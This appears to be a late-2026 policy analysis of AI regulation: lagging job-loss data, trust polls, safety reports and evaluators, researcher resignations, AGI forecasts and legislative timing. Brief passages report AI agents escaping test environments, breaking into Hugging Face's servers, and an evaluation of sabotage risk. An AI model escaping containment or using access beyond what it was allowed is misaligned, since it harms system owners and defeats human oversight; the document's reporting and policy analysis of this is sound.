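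Those who want to act early reply that, if Goldman is right about when companies make their cuts, clear evidence may arrive only with a recession, which would be the worst time to start. During the pandemic, the number of claims overwhelmed state unemployment systems, which took months to pay emergency benefits.

Waiting does more harm when data arrive late. Suppose AI eliminates 11,000 jobs a month in 2027, Goldman's estimate for mid-2026, and the monthly figure doubles each year. Suppose also that lawmakers see each year's losses two years late, the time the House draft allows for its study of assistance.

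| End of year | Jobs lost per month | Total lost since January 2027 | Total lawmakers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11,000 | 132,000 | 0 |
| 2028 | 22,000 | 396,000 | 0 |
| 2029 | 44,000 | 924,000 | 132,000 |
| 2030 | 88,000 | 1,980,000 | 396,000 |

At the end of 2029, lawmakers would see only 132,000 of the 924,000 job losses, and a monthly rate one-quarter of the true one. If they then took a year to pass a program for those 132,000 workers, nearly 2 million people would have lost jobs by the time it began. If losses became visible after three months instead of two years, lawmakers would have seen 792,000 of them at the end of 2029.

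The result depends on the assumed doubling. If losses stayed at 11,000 a month, lawmakers would still see only a third of the total at the end of 2029, but they would know the correct monthly rate. If losses had stopped, the same delay could lead them to fund a program for a problem that was already over.

The monthly unemployment rate would not fill the gap, because even if all 924,000 people were still looking for work, they would raise it by only about half a percentage point, which could look like an ordinary slowdown. Payroll records are more useful because they show age and occupation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes monthly figures by age and occupation, using payroll data that ADP shares voluntarily.

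The case for acting early is strongest for better data and faster benefit systems, which would be useful in any recession. It is weaker for investment accounts. Anthropic argues that the accounts must start before job losses are visible because they need time to grow. But at 7 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to only about $1,225 in three years, and the company admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses that come soon.

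Congress could also pass a program now that pays out only if conditions worsen, as both companies suggest for expanded aid. This would avoid much of the cost of acting too early, and workers would not have to wait for a new law. Lawmakers would still have to choose what triggers the payments. National unemployment is easy to measure, but at 4.0 percent it does not reflect the trouble among young workers. A trigger based on hiring in occupations exposed to AI would start payments sooner, but it could also pay for losses that AI did not cause.

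## Public trust: what companies promise and what people believe

Few Americans trust AI companies to act responsibly, and slightly fewer trust the government to regulate them. Companies try to win that trust by publishing safety reports, inviting outside testers, advertising, and backing rules to protect children. Legislators have written some of these practices into law, so what companies do to look trustworthy can shape what the law later requires of them.

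### What pollsters asked

The most detailed recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly". It had asked the same questions in August 2024.

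| Confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much or none | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Americans' confidence in companies barely changed in 18 months, while their confidence in the government fell. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, whereas Republicans were more skeptical in 2024. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so some of these answers probably reflect views of President Trump rather than of AI.

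In the same survey, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist that month found that 58 percent trusted AI little or not at all. But that question was about the technology, and a person can distrust a chatbot's answers without having a view of the company that made it.

The best figures on support for safety rules are from 2025. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults that spring. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question combined safety with data security, which is popular by itself, and the only drawback of rules it included was slower progress.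 The result is good evidence that people want some rules, but legislators can't infer from it whether people want licensed auditors or a power to halt a model.

People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to regulate. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

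### Why wide support moves few votes

People can support AI rules in a survey without giving up anything else they want, but when they vote for Congress, they have to choose one candidate and weigh AI against prices, health care, immigration and other issues. Someone who strongly supports AI rules may still vote for a candidate who opposes them.

Candidates may also agree on AI safety. In New York's 12th District, both leading Democrats campaigned on it, so a voter who cared only about that issue had little to choose between. Matt Sledge reported in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that candidates in the general election also competed to appear the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. If both candidates adopt the popular position, public opinion has already had some effect, but the election result won't show it or give the winner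 much reason to act quickly.

Opponents of a bill need far fewer people than its supporters do. Sledge suggested that the AI super PACs may have backed candidates in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members who can stop regulation are as useful as members who can pass it.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, disagrees that voters care little about AI. LaCasse reports that Foster told Politico it is consistently one of the top issues, "if not the top issue", when he talks to voters at home. But people who approach their congressman are not a random sample, and Foster was arguing for a new committee on AI at the time.

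### Safety reports, outside evaluators and advertisements

California's SB 53 requires safety reports and forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so readers can rely on the reports a little more. But if a developer chooses a poor test, even an honest report of the results can reassure readers without good reason.

Outside evaluators address part of this problem. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic showed METR material it had cut from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it publicly criticized parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

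After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company brought in METR, which published a detailed account in late August. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the attack, was due to speak at a closed briefing for members of Congress in September, according to LaCasse. Evaluators can thus give lawmakers technical information that does not come from a company's lobbyists.

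Anthropic chose to show METR the cut material and OpenAI chose to invite METR, and either company could refuse next time. Illinois's audit requirements remove that choice, though companies will still pick their auditors.

Advertising is the least informative method. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbot conversations, shortly after OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT. Altman called the commercials dishonest. Customers can easily check a promise to keep a product free of advertisements, but Anthropic's recent statement that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", quoted in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), is much harder to check because outsiders rarely see when the two conflict. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies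 for deceptive claims, but it would struggle to prove that a claim this general was false.

### The California ballot proposal

Child safety is where a company's effort to win trust has led most directly to a law. In 2025, the California legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, sponsored the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying it might lead to a total ban on children's use of these products, but promised to work on another bill.

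Common Sense Media then planned to put its own measure before California's voters, and OpenAI planned a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense wanted new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win.

On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. The measure would have amended the state constitution, so legislators could not have corrected it as easily as an ordinary law.

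Other child safety groups opposed the measure. In March, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw it, saying that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, and the coalition wrote that a company with OpenAI's record should not write the rules.

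OpenAI and Common Sense halted the campaign, so Californians never voted on the measure. By March 26, Common Sense was supporting a new attempt in the legislature. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill that followed as building on the ballot measure's framework. The June version of SB 1119 required yearly independent audits under rules written by the state attorney general, and it let children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue for damages. Prosecutors could seek up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation.

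The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed that version unless legislators amended it. OpenAI supported the final bill and wrote to Newsom on August 28 that the bill built on the company's own work, including the ballot measure (OpenAI, 2026). Newsom signed it on September 10. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing methods with ChatGPT.

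OpenAI therefore got a law on a subject it had chosen, but legislators decided its contents. The company may have influenced some details. The June version would have barred chatbots from keeping a memory of children's conversations unless a parent agreed. In its August letter, OpenAI called memory "integral" to its product for teenagers and praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses" of it. Legislators may have softened the clause at OpenAI's request, or OpenAI may have decided it could accept it.

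### Two resignations and three dismissals

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer, both companies had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

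Coxon's warning was mostly a judgment, and the public could not check what he had seen. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. His reply made the warning more credible, because a senior employee has little to gain from admitting this about his own employer. The admission was also a kind of transparency, though one that would make most people trust the company's products less.

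David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

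OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A reasonable defense of iterative deployment is that real users find problems that no laboratory test would. But the approach works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, requiring more reports would not help much, because a company can describe its tests accurately and still leave itself too little time to act on the results.

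The facts of the third case are in dispute. Around the beginning of October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

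Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accuse it of putting its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

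Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to keep some information secret, such as security weaknesses an attacker could use, and an employee can break a legitimate rule with good intentions. But the same rule can keep an evaluator from learning about a danger. The messages to METR, the policy in force at the time, and METR's account of what it received would resolve much of the dispute.

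Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. California's whistleblower protections might not help them. SB 53 protects covered employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A legislature that relies on outside evaluation could protect those reports too, except for details that would help someone steal or attack a model.

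### Did the alarm speed up Congress?

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing three senators together on one bill. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks between Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive. But the senators had been negotiating before the August recess, so he more likely revived their bill than brought them together. OpenAI also began urging Congress to act the day after he resigned, which makes it hard to separate the effect of his resignation from that of OpenAI's appeals.

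| | June to August 2026 | September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety bills | House draft published; FRONTIER Act introduced | Senate talks resumed, then stalled; Senator Sanders planned a ban on developing superintelligence |
| Committee work | House committees approved eleven AI bills | Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack |
| Plans for the next Congress | None prominent | Democrats in both chambers proposed select committees on AI |
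| Federal frontier safety laws enacted | None | None |

Congress paid more attention to AI safety after September but did not legislate any faster. An election campaign was under way, leaving little time to pass bills, so public alarm may have more effect in an ordinary year.

The proposed House committee might have a more lasting effect because its subpoena power would let it demand companies' internal records. Foster and Representative Ted Lieu led the push for it, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea. The main obstacle was that Democrats on existing committees might not want to give up their authority over AI.

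California moved faster on chatbots used by children. Newsom signed SB 1119 eleven months after vetoing AB 1064, and the state senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0. Legislators had finished the bill before Coxon resigned, so his warning played no part in its passage. They responded to named victims, lawsuits by their families, and a harm any parent could understand. Concern about catastrophic risk has fewer of these advantages, because the worst harms have not happened and the proposed remedies are technical.

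### Data centers in the midterms

Data center construction was the AI issue that most clearly reached voters in November. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them helped shape key races and contributed to Democratic victories. In South Carolina, for example, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline." The Intercept cites Gallup polling that found Americans opposed to data centers in their area, and Sledge connects the change in public opinion to the AI super PACs' lower spending in the general election.

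It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats did well across the country, including in places with no proposed data center. A researcher could check whether the swing to Democrats was larger in districts with disputed projects than in politically similar districts without any.

Voters who oppose data centers may not want what AI safety groups want. Their usual complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise and land. A utility regulator could satisfy many of them by making developers pay for new power lines, but this would do nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Still, the issue gives politicians a reason to look tough on AI companies, and some may see voting for safety audits as an easy way to do that.

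### Evidence on transparency and outside checks

Companies that favor disclosure argue that published reports earn trust because anyone can read them, compare them and catch mistakes. Their critics think people will trust only a check that the company does not control. Anthropic now partly agrees with the critics, and wrote in June that self-assessment is not enough. The public also seems to agree. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72 percent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, far more than chose the government or the companies.

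Pew found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59 percent between August 2024 and February 2026, even though companies published many more safety reports in that period and California's law took effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that disclosure builds trust, but most people never read a safety report, and confidence might have fallen without the reports.

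An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could describe the same AI company to randomly chosen groups, telling one that the company tests its own models, another that it hires an evaluator, and a third that a public body assigns an evaluator the company cannot dismiss. If only the third group trusted the company more, the critics would be right about what earns trust. The researchers should then tell every group that the tests had found a serious problem, because good testing will sometimes find one, and companies need to know whether admitting it hurts them more than hiding it.

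Independent testing may not be enough to earn public trust if the results stay secret. In August, the White House shared details of its voluntary framework for testing frontier models with a few technology companies but not with the public, so voters could not judge it. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

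Good advertising can also win a company trust it doesn't deserve. Researchers could check whether company reports deserve trust by comparing them with what outsiders find. Auditors in Illinois will begin examining large developers in 2027, while the same companies continue to publish reports under California's law. If the auditors repeatedly find serious problems that the reports left out, disclosure alone is inadequate. If they find none, the reports may be accurate or the auditors may be lenient. A regulator could tell which by giving auditors a test case with known flaws and counting how many they catch.

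## How soon might powerful AI arrive, and how long does a law take?

Researchers and executives who forecast powerful AI for the same year often have different systems in mind. A program that can do the office work most people can do would probably come years before one that outperforms every scientist, so a law could be in time for the second but too late for the first. The main forecasts as of early December 2026 use these definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related milestones:

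| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI: an AI agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Full AGI: the whole range of human thinking, including feats such as new scientific theories | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years from October 2026 |
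| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
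| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg explained his definitions and gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he gave the 65 percent figure, which he called provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

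Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. He has proposed a demanding test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity. He also expects AGI sooner than Legg does. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's intervals would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, while Hassabis's forecast points to late 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis's forecast earlier in the year was three to five years.

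The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Its current estimates, set out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the same assumption. In a conversation published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI will beat every expert before 2029 above 50 percent, while Erdil put it at 20 percent. They agreed that even 20 percent was high enough to require a serious plan.

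### The evidence for early dates

Most of the early forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that such a loop would cause an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The index shows how fast models are improving on tests, but no score corresponds to any of the milestones in the table, so nobody can work out an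 arrival date from the trend.

METR used the same index to study Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project uses for AI's effect.

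That result surprised the forecasters, because in August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They then made simple extrapolations of research skill, employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated. These gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's finding, gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate.

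Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company told investors it "may imminently meet".

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, where computers can check many results quickly, but not whether an AI that excels at this research would soon become an excellent surgeon, diplomat or factory manager. People who expect slow progress think that step requires data from outside AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments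 caused some of the acceleration. The objection about other fields counts more against the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than against the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that advances in the lab change the economy only after companies build products, people learn to use them, and organizations change how they work, and that each of these steps can happen only so fast. They do not give a date for AGI.

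Narayanan restated the argument at a machine learning conference in July 2026. He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He took that possibility seriously but said no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

METR's report, published four months later, concerns the exception Narayanan had named. If the acceleration continues and spreads beyond AI research, his framework would, by his own account, no longer apply. If it stays inside AI laboratories, both sides could be partly right, because AI would get much better while most businesses changed slowly.

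### Forecasters' interests and records

Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, and forecasts of rapid progress can attract customers, investors and staff. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio points out that this happened shortly before Anthropic planned to list its shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Outsiders therefore cannot check the best evidence for a finding that probably makes the company more valuable.

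People who sell AI technology do not always share the same view. In January 2025, Amodei also forecast that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would arrive in two to three years. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for slower progress so that work on risks can keep up, which an executive interested only in creating excitement would have little reason to do. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, yet his median forecast is one of the latest. The AI Futures Project sells no AI model, but it campaigns for a pause, and short timelines strengthen its case. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book based on their framework.

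Forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide than their motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with good records on world events underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion would give a range from late 2028 to late 2035, but the pattern may not hold for longer forecasts.

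The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. But by November, AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

These forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt "somewhat more confident" after improving their model. Three months later they revised it sharply. A legislature could begin drafting a law when one forecast came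 out and vote on it after the forecasters had moved their dates by more than a year.

### How long three laws took

Legislative speed varies widely among three laws that impose duties on frontier developers. Enactment time runs from the first proposal to the final text, and preparation time runs from the final text to the day the duties take effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
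|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | January 7, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | April 21, 2021 |
| Final text | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | June 13, 2024 |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Fines become possible | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Proposal to duties | 12 months | 22 months | 51 months |
| Proposal to fines | 12 months | 22 months | 63 months |

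California took almost nine months to enact SB 53 and allowed three more for preparation. New York took nearly 13 months to settle its final text, including amendments the governor had negotiated, and allowed nine more. The European Union took about 38 months to enact its law and allowed almost 14 more. The European Commission then could not fine developers of general-purpose models for another year. Developers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, more than six years after the original proposal.

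How long a law takes depends heavily on the starting date used. The EU's 2021 proposal came before ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. CSIS says the EU "scrambled" to add rules for generative AI in 2023. The European Parliament adopted its version of those rules on June 14, 2023, and the duties began less than 26 months later. Counted from that date, Europe was only a few months slower than New York.

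California looks slower if the count includes its failed first attempt. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, nearly 23 months before his second attempt, SB 53, took effect. But SB 53 had no disclosure rules until July 2025, and those rules, which are now its most important duties, took effect less than six months later.

A comparison of enacted laws also leaves out the stricter bills that never passed. SB 53 was fast partly because the largest developers already did most of what it required. A law that made them change their products or wait for approval would probably take longer, so 12 months is close to the best case.

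Congress may struggle to match it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could veto it. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. If the new Congress passed the same text as quickly as California passed SB 53, in about nine months, those frameworks would not be due until about October 2028.

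### Will the law come in time?

A safeguard is in time if enactment time plus preparation time is shorter than the legislative window. If the window closes when powerful AI arrives, a law that legislators start in January 2027 and that takes 12 months is in time only if powerful AI arrives after January 2028.

Nobody knows the arrival date, so the comparison has to use probabilities. Let *S* be the date when legislators start, *E* the enactment time, *P* the preparation time and *A* the date of arrival. Then:

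Chance that the law is in time = probability that *A* is later than *S* + *E* + *P*

Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent. A law as fast as SB 53 would therefore have a 35 percent chance of taking effect before minimal AGI arrives. The next table repeats the calculation for slower laws and other forecasts, counting from January 2027 to the date a law's duties begin.

| Law as fast as | Duties begin | Before minimal AGI (Legg) | Before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Before AI that beats every expert (Erdil) |
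|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2028 | 35% | 35–65% | At least 80% |
| RAISE Act | November 2028 | At most 35% | At most 65% | At least 80% |
| EU AI Act | April 2031 | At most 35% | At most 65% | At most 80% |

Many entries are only limits because each forecaster gave a probability for a single date. A later law cannot have a better chance of taking effect in time than an earlier one, and Erdil's 20 percent covers the whole period up to the end of 2028. His median date for full automation is 2040, so even a law as slow as the EU's would have a better than even chance of taking effect first.

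We can turn Legg's limits into estimates by assuming that the monthly chance of minimal AGI arriving stays constant until it arrives. His 65 percent covers about 13 months, from late November 2026 to the end of 2027, which works out to about 8 percent a month. At that rate, a law at New York's speed has a 16 percent chance of being in time, and one at the EU's speed about 1.5 percent. These estimates are probably too low for slow laws. If minimal AGI had not arrived by the start of 2028, we would suspect that developers had met an obstacle, and the monthly chance should then fall.

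Under the same assumption, if Congress started in July 2027 instead of January, a law that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in July 2028. Its chance of taking effect before powerful AI arrives would drop from 35 to about 22 percent. On Erdil's forecast, that chance would still be at least 80 percent.

All these figures assume that the law passes. If Congress had a 50 percent chance of passing it, and that chance did not depend on when AI arrived, the 35 percent would fall to 17.5 percent.

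### Where the calculation can mislead

Each safeguard has its own deadline, after which it becomes useless. That deadline depends on the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, and may not be the date powerful AI arrives.

Job losses would probably come after arrival, because employers need time to reorganize. A benefits program that started two years after minimal AGI might still reach most of the people who needed it. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that someone who misuses a model can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. Some harm has already occurred before any of these milestones, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Governments may have less time to legislate protections against attacks of that kind than any forecast in the table suggests.

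Governments may also have little time to regulate how companies use AI internally. Lifland and colleagues worry most about a company using a misaligned AI researcher, one that does not reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, to build its successors. A rule on internal use would have to be in force before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, which they expect in 2027, and even a law made as quickly as SB 53 would probably be too late.

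A late law can still do a lot of good. Companies would keep releasing new models after the first powerful one, so an incident reporting rule that missed the first dangerous model could help officials deal with later ones. The calculation counts a law that arrives one month late as a complete failure, which makes sense only for harms that cannot be undone. One such harm is the theft of a model by a foreign government, since no law can make that government give back the copy. An AI system that has escaped human control might be another.

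The count from January 2027 also leaves out powers governments already have, such as those in the three laws above and the export controls federal officials used against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The formula treats the time needed to enact a law as fixed, but that time may grow as AI companies become wealthier and the government depends more on their products. If a model became essential to defense, tax collection and hospitals, officials would find it harder to threaten its maker with suspension, and lawmakers might take longer to agree on any rule the company opposed. Starting work on a law a year later would then delay its enactment by more than a year.

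Public alarm could speed lawmakers up, as it did with California's law on children's use of chatbots. But a law passed after a serious accident would be too late to prevent that accident.

### Should legislators hurry?

The case for legislating quickly is that if Legg or the AI Futures Project is roughly right, a legislature that waits for clear evidence will probably act after powerful AI has arrived. Todd's comparison strengthens this case, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Officials also need legal powers in place before an emergency, so a statute that lets the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model has value even if the department never uses it.

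Some people who expect powerful AI soon doubt that even a law passed quickly would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks researchers need many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. If so, the time needed to prepare includes scientific work that a legal deadline can't speed up. A law that required proof of safety could work only by keeping a superintelligent model off the market until someone found that proof.

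The opposing argument is that fear of missing the deadline makes bad law more likely. Legislators in a hurry hold fewer hearings and rely more on existing drafts, which the companies have ready. Haste could therefore increase the influence of the firms that the law is supposed to restrain.

Mistakes in emergency laws can last. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Intelligence agencies later used one of its sections to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. Mistakes in a hurried AI law that overrode state rules could also last, because states could not correct them.

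Kapoor and Narayanan developed this worry in May 2026, when they argued against "extraordinary" government intervention. They use the term for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They note that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they expect rival states to match the leading models within months.

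They want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defenses spread across society, and warn that governments that neglect it may later have to take harsher and less effective measures. By their criteria, SB 53 is quite ordinary, since it mostly requires disclosure and passed through the normal legislative process. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is more extraordinary because officials could use it before any harm had happened. But Congress would have created it in the usual way, and developers could demand a hearing.

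Hassabis has also argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation," he said. He has an interest in that conclusion, because he is an executive at a company that would have to obey the rules. Kanchwala notes that this argument is somewhat at odds with a warning Hassabis reportedly gave about a week earlier, that the industry faced a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their standards.

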